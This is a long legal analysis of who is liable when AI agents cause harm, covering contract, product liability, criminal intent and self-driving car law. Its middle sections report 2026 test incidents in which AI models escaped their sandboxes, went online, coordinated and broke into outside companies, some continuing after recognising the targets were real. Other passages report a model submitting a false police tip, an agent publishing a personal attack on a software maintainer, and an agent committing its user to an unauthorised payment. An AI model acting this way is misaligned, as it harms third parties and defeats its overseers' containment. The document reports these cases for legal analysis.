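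Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew. Because programs had made the trades, the court looked at what the programmer had known from the time of writing the program until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. It asked whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and had tried to take advantage of that. B2C2's programmer had wanted to protect the company from unusual market conditions. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges upheld Quoine's liability.

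The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so a programmer could know in advance how they would respond. But someone who tells a language-model agent to find good trades may never have considered the offer it makes. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when nobody was involved at the time the contract was made. A court could look at the user's, but if the user knew nothing, the rule would protect the company whose agent had exploited a stranger's obvious error.

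Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999). Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. If a firm's purchasing agent orders a thousand chairs instead of ten, the firm will probably have to accept them unless the seller knew the order was a mistake. The firm can limit this risk by telling suppliers in advance how much its agent may spend.

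### Duties that a principal cannot hand over

Under English law, some duties are non-delegable, which means they stay with an organisation even when somebody else does the work. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it took on.

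Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) agrees that a defect is unlikely to remove liability. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the trust can sue the developer for a contribution if the developer was at fault. The patient therefore does not have to work out who in the supply chain made the mistake, and the trust bears the risk that the developer cannot pay.

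In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for a contractor's careless swimming lesson, but one of its conditions was that the contractor had been negligent. That condition is hard to apply to a diagnostic tool, which cannot be negligent. If the developer was careless, the patient can point to that. But suppose everyone was careful and the tool still missed a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. A judge could apply the radiologist's standard to the tool, since the trust would have been liable for a radiologist who made the same mistake. Or the judge could require a careless human, and the patient would lose. The first approach fits the purpose of the duty better, because a hospital should not owe its patients less when it replaces a doctor with software.

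These duties depend on a special relationship or an especially dangerous activity. The firm with the overdue invoices has no such relationship with its debtor, so the debtor cannot use this rule.

### Liability for a defective agent

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The claimant does not need to prove carelessness, but showing that an agent did harm is not enough. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, with help from rules on disclosure and presumptions. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect.

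Under the Directive, a court assessing a product's safety must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after its release. According to the recitals, the Directive's introductory explanations, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, as it will with many AI agents.

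Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer of flawed software therefore still has to pay in full when a hacker exploits a security flaw, even though the hacker acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. The injured person's own fault, however, can reduce or remove the award.

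Foreseeability still plays a limited role. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is much harder than showing that a reasonable company would have missed the defect, and the Directive lets member states remove the defence in some circumstances.

The Directive also limits claims for harm caused by a defective AI agent. Only individuals can sue, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. They cannot claim for property used only for work or data used professionally.

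| Harm from a defective AI agent | Can the victim claim against the developer under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool misses a patient's tumour | Yes, for personal injury |
| A home assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for loss of data |
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | No; the victim is a company and the data is professional |
| A debt-collecting agent empties someone's bank account | No, if the only loss is financial |
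| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age | No; discrimination alone is not covered damage |

The Directive usually places liability on the developer, as the agent's manufacturer, rather than on the principal, the firm that uses the agent. The principal can become liable as a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it.

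Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, claimants cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret, as far as its wording allows, consistently with the Directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It also covered harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims of those harms must rely on national law or other EU rules.

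Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the British and European positions as different regulatory philosophies. The UK's strict liability probably does not cover most chatbots because the Taskforce, according to Mills & Reeve, doubts that pure software counts as "goods". A patient harmed at home by a medical chatbot could therefore be able to claim without proving fault in France but have to prove negligence in England.

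The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer. This would reverse the usual argument about autonomy, because a developer's lack of intent would help to establish its liability rather than serve as a defence. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. It would not make the firm that deployed the agent pay unless that firm was also the developer.

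### Who still has no remedy

People who lose only money to a stranger's carefully supervised agent are the most exposed. If the firm with the overdue invoices had taken reasonable care, neither attribution nor product liability would cover the debtor's loss. If the agent took more than the debt, the firm would probably have to return the excess, because English law lets people recover money that someone else has no right to keep, even if that person did nothing wrong. But the debtor might also have missed its payroll and paid overdraft charges, with no clear way to recover those losses.

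A business customer can be in a similar position despite having a contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers' terms of service often cap liability, require private arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. The Directive stops manufacturers from using contracts to avoid liability to injured individuals, but it doesn't protect a company like PocketOS whose agent has deleted its business data. Such a company depends on the terms it accepted and, if those provide no remedy, on its own insurance.

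## Can someone be guilty of a crime that their agent chose to commit?

Someone who orders an AI agent to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it personally, but someone whose agent breaks the law while doing a lawful task is usually not guilty of a crime, even if they were careless enough to lose a civil case. That difference mattered in 2026, when several leading companies' AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. By early December, no prosecutor was known to have charged anyone.

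### What the prosecution has to prove about a human

Most serious crimes require both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The usual states are intention, knowledge and recklessness, which all concern what a particular person was actually thinking. In a negligence case, by contrast, a firm can be liable for a risk it never considered.

This is why autonomy weakens criminal responsibility more than civil responsibility. A human who chooses the target and the method has intended the whole plan. The more the agent decides, the less the human can have intended. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes autonomy as a shield for users, deployers and developers, because it obscures intent and foreseeability. The paper proposes that courts use an agent's observable features as evidence, with its pursuit of goals standing in for intent and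 its safety design for the standard of care. That could help in a civil case, but it is risky in a criminal trial, because an agent's determined search for a password shows what the agent was trying to do even if nobody at the firm wanted it.

In English law, people intend a result if they aim at it. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury can also find intention if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew that. Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices knew there was a one in fifty chance that its agent would misuse a password. Knowing this might make the firm negligent, but a one in fifty chance is far from a virtual certainty.

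### Using an innocent agent

Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone else. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and while she was out, her five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction. The child was an "innocent agent", meaning someone who carries out a crime without being guilty of it, usually because they are too young or don't know the facts.

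The mother was guilty of murder because she intended the baby's death, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned and a child made the final choice. A user who tells an AI agent to empty somebody's bank account is in the same position, whatever method the agent picks. But if the mother had honestly believed that the bottle contained medicine, she would not have been guilty of murder.

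Prosecutors may not need this doctrine for software, because a court can treat the software as a tool. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" to get access they know is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require them to have a particular computer in mind, so a user who tells an agent to break into some accounts commits it even if the agent chooses the victims. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves.

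### Recklessness and gross negligence

Recklessness requires less than intention, but the defendant must still have been aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged eleven and twelve set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions, holding that people are reckless only if they know of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to them, to take it. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, likewise requires that the defendant "consciously" disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

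A firm whose staff never imagined that an agent might log in to a customer's account was therefore not reckless, though it may have been negligent. Its position would be worse if staff had seen the agent try a stranger's password the week before and left it running. But recklessness is enough only for some offences. For the Computer Misuse Act's more serious offences, which cover damage and disruption, recklessness about the harm can be enough, but the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

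A person can be grossly negligent without being aware of the risk, but in English law gross negligence is a crime mainly when someone dies. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the manslaughter conviction of an anaesthetist who had failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The jury had to decide whether his conduct was bad enough to be criminal. A hospital manager who left a dangerous AI agent unsupervised could face the same charge after a patient's death.

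*R v Rose* (2017) would make that manager harder to convict. An optometrist had failed to examine the inside of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor could not rely on warnings in an agent's logs if the manager had never read them.

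### When the defendant is a company

In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. As Mukherjee and Chang note, the Supreme Court upheld this kind of liability against a railway company in 1909. English law has traditionally required the guilty person to be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket company escaped conviction over a misleading price because the shop manager at fault was too junior. Since December 2023, English law has also made a company guilty of fraud and other listed economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority.

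All these rules require a guilty human. So does the newer English offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations. An employee or other "associated person" must have committed the fraud, and an AI agent cannot be an associated person. If a company replaces a dishonest clerk with an agent that deceives customers in the same way, the company may not be guilty of any crime. Schneier's worry about employers who replace staff with AI therefore applies to crimes as well.

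### Offences that need no guilty mind

Some offences require no intention, knowledge or carelessness. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, in a yard that drained into a river. Someone who was never identified opened the tap, and the diesel ran into the river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, even though a stranger might have opened the tap on purpose.

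Lord Hoffmann said that the company had to have done something to cause the pollution, but that keeping the diesel there in that way was enough. Another person's act would break the chain of causation only if it was extraordinary, rather than "a normal and familiar fact of life". Vandalism is ordinary in this sense, but a terrorist attack is not. The company did not need to have foreseen what this particular person would do.

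Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run a treatment works, and the agent opens a valve that releases sewage into a river. The company would probably be guilty of a similar offence if courts treated agents' surprising choices as an ordinary fact of life. Arguing that agents often do strange things would be an especially poor defence, because it would support the view that such choices are ordinary.

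But few crimes work this way. In *Kennedy*, the heroin case, the House of Lords said that *Empress Car* did not set general rules of causation for criminal law. Courts also presume that Parliament meant a serious offence to require a guilty mind unless the statute indicates otherwise.

### Three versions of the overdue invoices

In the invoice example, the firm's agent used a debtor's password to transfer the money owed. Gross negligence manslaughter does not apply because nobody died, and no strict liability offence fits. The table shows how the other routes apply to the three versions of the facts, with unauthorised access as the main offence.

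| Route to guilt | An employee ordered the login and transfer | The firm asked only for payment | The firm never mentioned debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as an instrument | Employee guilty | Nobody guilty, unless someone intended the agent to log in this way | Nobody guilty |
| Recklessness | Not needed, since the employee intended the access | Not enough for this offence, even if someone knew of the risk | Not enough, and harder to prove |
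| Corporate liability | Likely in the US; in England, depends mainly on the employee's seniority | Only if a human is guilty | Only if a human is guilty |

In the first version, the employee might still avoid a theft conviction, because under English law taking money is not dishonest if you honestly believe you have a legal right to take it. That belief is no defence to unauthorised access if the employee knew that the debtor had not agreed to the login.

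The second version can turn into the first. Suppose a manager notices the transfer, is pleased, and sets the agent to work on the next debtor, expecting it to do the same. The manager intends the second login, though not the first. The agent is equally autonomous both times, and only the manager's knowledge has changed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) states that "Nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of the models' hacking ability, in which agents had to exploit flaws in test software. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced their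 usual safeguards to see what they could do. Some got online anyway, shared what they had found, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the tasks.

People at OpenAI had missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that discovery was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. Staff did not connect the agents with the attack until 20 July.

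One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that and carried on, those words would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, but an agent's reasoning does not prove what any human knew.

In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved treating a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. On that approach, OpenAI knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, even if the leaders responsible in July did not. But that knowledge falls far short of intending agents to enter another company's computers, and combining what employees knew does not create an intention that none of them had.

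Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the attack, according to Above the Law. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) describes a Senate inquiry involving Senator Josh Hawley. Delaware's Department of Justice later served its own subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). None of these three investigations is a criminal charge.

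The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law and seeks court orders, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST must first show that it was harmed itself, and as evidence it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident.

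LASST also relies on section 1714.46, California's bar on blaming the AI's autonomy. But the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system, or causes access to it, without permission, and barring that defense does not prove that OpenAI knew anything. LASST's stronger argument may be that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to stop them, an allegation that Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. LASST would still need to prove that people at OpenAI knew this and connect that knowledge to the break-in at Hugging Face.

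### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model was asked to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

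| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
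| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped after concluding that it was real |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In September, it concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had behaved with "recklessness". It was most worried about Mythos 5, which kept insisting it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not.

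Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean a model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, but a criminal court would have to decide whether a human was reckless. The people running the tests apparently believed that the machines were offline, which makes it hard to show that they knowingly risked an attack on a real company. They could still have been negligent for not checking this.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report similar incidents, which Meta and Google confirmed. Any prosecution would raise the same question about human knowledge. No charge, settlement or lawsuit is known to have followed the Anthropic, Meta or Google break-ins. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs,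 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### The false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The model filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes its message: "I may have information regarding this case."

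Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model was working on live websites, and nobody at Anthropic stopped the form from reaching the police or promptly noticed that it had.

The tip seems to fit a Pennsylvania law that makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. An Anthropic employee who had told the model to send the tip could have been guilty of that crime. But the employees had asked for example tasks on random pages, and no human is known to have chosen this one. Nobody is known to have faced a charge or a lawsuit over the tip.

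### What US hacking law would demand

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory published on 30 July, found no criminal cases under the Act involving an AI agent that hacked on its own. It distinguishes situations where the user orders a break-in, where the agent breaks in while following a vague instruction, and where the agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The firm thinks the first would be straightforward to prosecute and the last very hard.

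Alston & Bird suggests that when an agent's instructions were vague, courts may have to consider whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to satisfy the Act's mental requirements. This brings the civil idea of foreseeability into criminal law. A firm that should have foreseen a break-in was careless, but it did not intend it or know about it.

Wilful blindness gives prosecutors a better argument, because courts treat it as a substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A firm would meet this test if it suspected that its agent was entering customers' accounts and switched off the logs to avoid finding out, but not if it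 merely failed to read them.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see another possibility in the part of the CFAA that covers someone who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it gave a powerful model a hacking task, switched off its safeguards and left it a limited connection to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must also have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test software on its own systems, which it was free to allow, and it had tried to keep them away from other people's systems.

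Their main precedent has the same limitation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed many machines. In *United States v Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to do any damage. But Morris had designed the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. His case would help a prosecutor against a user who ordered a break-in and misjudged the harm, but much less against a user who never wanted a break-in.

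A company can acquire the necessary knowledge while its agent is running. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission. A judge granted a preliminary injunction after finding that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims. Alston & Bird notes that the judge focused on Amazon's allegation that the access had continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop, rather than on who had directed each visit. The case was civil and the injunction was on hold during an appeal, but a company that receives a clear objection and leaves its agent running will struggle to argue that it did not intend the later visits.

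### What Executive Order 14409 changes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of existing criminal laws, including the CFAA and the federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws, against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this directive as an ongoing task with no deadline.

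The order may make a prosecution more likely, but it does not make anyone guilty who was not guilty before, because only Congress can remove the intent requirement from the CFAA. The order also gives victims no right enforceable against the government, so Hugging Face could not use it to force a prosecution. Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that "did not exist just a few months ago", but this is true only in the sense that prosecutors may be more interested in them.

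A larger change would be a new offence aimed at the human decision to release or test a dangerous agent. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in English law because the basic hacking offence requires intent. It asks whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. Such an offence would fit Simester's view that a conviction is personal, since it would punish people for their own choices, not the agent's.

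However, an offence based on negligence could discourage companies from looking for and reporting incidents. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic might have been less willing to search its records if every discovery could have led to a criminal charge for carelessness. An offence based on recklessness would discourage companies less, because it would apply only to people who knew of an unreasonable risk and took it anyway.

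## Does responsibility pass from the user to the developer as autonomy rises?

Some responsibility passes to the developer as autonomy rises, but the user usually keeps some, and the developer doesn't always take on what the user loses. British law will soon make a company, rather than the person in the car, responsible for the driving once the government has approved the car to drive itself. Below that threshold, American drivers have pleaded guilty or no contest after fatal crashes in which software was steering, and a jury in 2025 divided the blame between a driver and a carmaker. No statute sets a similar threshold for software agents.

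### How a British driver will stop being the driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary may authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that steers itself but needs a human to watch the road fails the test.

A car can qualify as self-driving in only some conditions. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a car that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight. The authorisation must state those limits and how the self-driving feature switches on and off. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and financial standing named in a public register.

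A driver who switches on an approved feature becomes the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the car and could take control but isn't controlling it. If the car then speeds or runs a red light, the Act protects that person from conviction. According to the notes, this is because the government will already have found the car safe without human monitoring, and because many driving offences require no guilty mind. The user must still hold a licence and stay fit to drive, and remains responsible for unpaid tolls. Anyone who tampers with the car to use the feature outside its approved limits loses the protection.

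The protection can also end after a "transition demand", an alert requiring the user to take over within a set time. The car issues one when it approaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway. The government must make rules ensuring that any lawful user, including one with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and give a second warning when the time runs out. After that, the user is answerable for driving offences like any other driver.

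Two further rules protect users from the car's mistakes. The car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails, the user is not guilty of any resulting offence. If a user takes over when the car is already in trouble, perhaps entering a bend too fast, they do not commit an offence that even a careful and competent driver could not have avoided. However, the person relying on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition demand had expired.

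According to the notes, the company is "legally responsible for the way an authorised automated vehicle drives", but the penalties for a traffic infraction are civil rather than criminal. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime under the Act if it gives false safety information or withholds required information. For vehicles that don't need anyone on board who can drive, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

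Compensation depends on an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to find out whether a faulty sensor or software update caused the accident.

No driver can use the new immunity yet. The government plans to implement the 2024 Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*), and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles. The government's draft, published for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), would require cars to drive as safely as "careful and competent human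 drivers". It does not cover the handover to a human, and the government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September 2026, but with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this driver stays legally responsible even while the software drives. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since May, but Popa reports that no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. The London Assembly Transport Committee found in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch in Europe.

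### Two crashes below the threshold

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly.

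In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether the software's errors broke the chain between her inattention and the death. The British Act would not have protected her, since her job was to monitor the car and intervene.

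In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite a similar outcome in California, where the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. They see it as an example of blame falling on the nearest human.

A civil jury was able to spread the blame more widely in *Benavides v Tesla* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so he still had to watch the road, but he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went straight through a junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

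Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, and put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

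Tesla was liable even though Autopilot had little autonomy, so a developer can be responsible while the user is still in control. McGee was careless in taking his eyes off the road, and the jury could also blame Tesla for designing and selling a system that made such carelessness more likely. Responsibility does not have to leave one party to reach another, even though percentages of fault must add up to 100. A more misleading system would have made Tesla more blameworthy without making McGee any more attentive.

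### Sorting agents by level

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, tries to apply the lessons of the British car laws to software agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can use. Users would bear most of the liability for agents that perform narrow tasks under close supervision, while developers would bear more of it for agents that choose and carry out tasks largely alone.

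The brief gives two different points at which responsibility starts to move from the user towards developers, level 3 in its summary and level 4 in its main text. The difference matters because agents that plan their own steps but check in with the user belong somewhere around those levels. The British Act avoids this problem by using a single test that a car either passes or fails.

Interface would hold the companies that build the model and the surrounding software jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. It also suggests that the most autonomous agents might be dangerous enough to justify strict liability. Stricter liability for those agents would give developers a reason to sell agents that ask before spending money.

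### Sorting each harmful step

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) classifies the harmful step instead of the whole agent. In pure tool use, the human directs each step, and ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective. In joint planning, the human and the agent divide the work. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

Yao would have a court distinguish joint planning from drift by looking for a goal set by a human, then for a chain of recorded subgoals and actions connecting it to the harmful step. Pursuing the human's goal in an unauthorised way still counts as joint planning, while drift means the agent pursued a new goal. The court would also ask whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it should have asked for confirmation first because the step was irreversible, affected outsiders or had legal consequences.

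One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

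Yao treats this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. The article compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Liability would therefore tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent agree to large payments without a spending cap. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent the power to make such deals.

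In joint planning, the agent may also advise while the human acts. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would expect professionals to check such advice, but would also hold the developer liable if its interface had presented the invented cases as real and hidden any uncertainty. The lawyers made the final decision, so a scale based only on who acts would leave out the developer's contribution.

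Yao compares drift to an employee going on a "frolic of his own". If a companion chatbot began encouraging self-harm unprompted, the user's responsibility would end, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

The comparison with a contractor explains why the user might avoid liability better than it explains why the developer should be liable. A client usually avoids liability because the injured person can sue the contractor instead. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, as the company that gave the agent dangerous tools. That rule may be sensible, but it needs its own justification, such as the developer's failure to include a spending cap. Clients can also be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable contractor, and the same should apply to users who carelessly choose an unsuitable agent.

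A bad method can also be hard to distinguish from a new goal. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. The attack could be seen as a way of getting the code accepted or as a new project. Yao thinks the incident moved from joint planning towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and returned to a question of joint planning when the agent published it without review. A court could reasonably disagree. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

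### When neither side is in control

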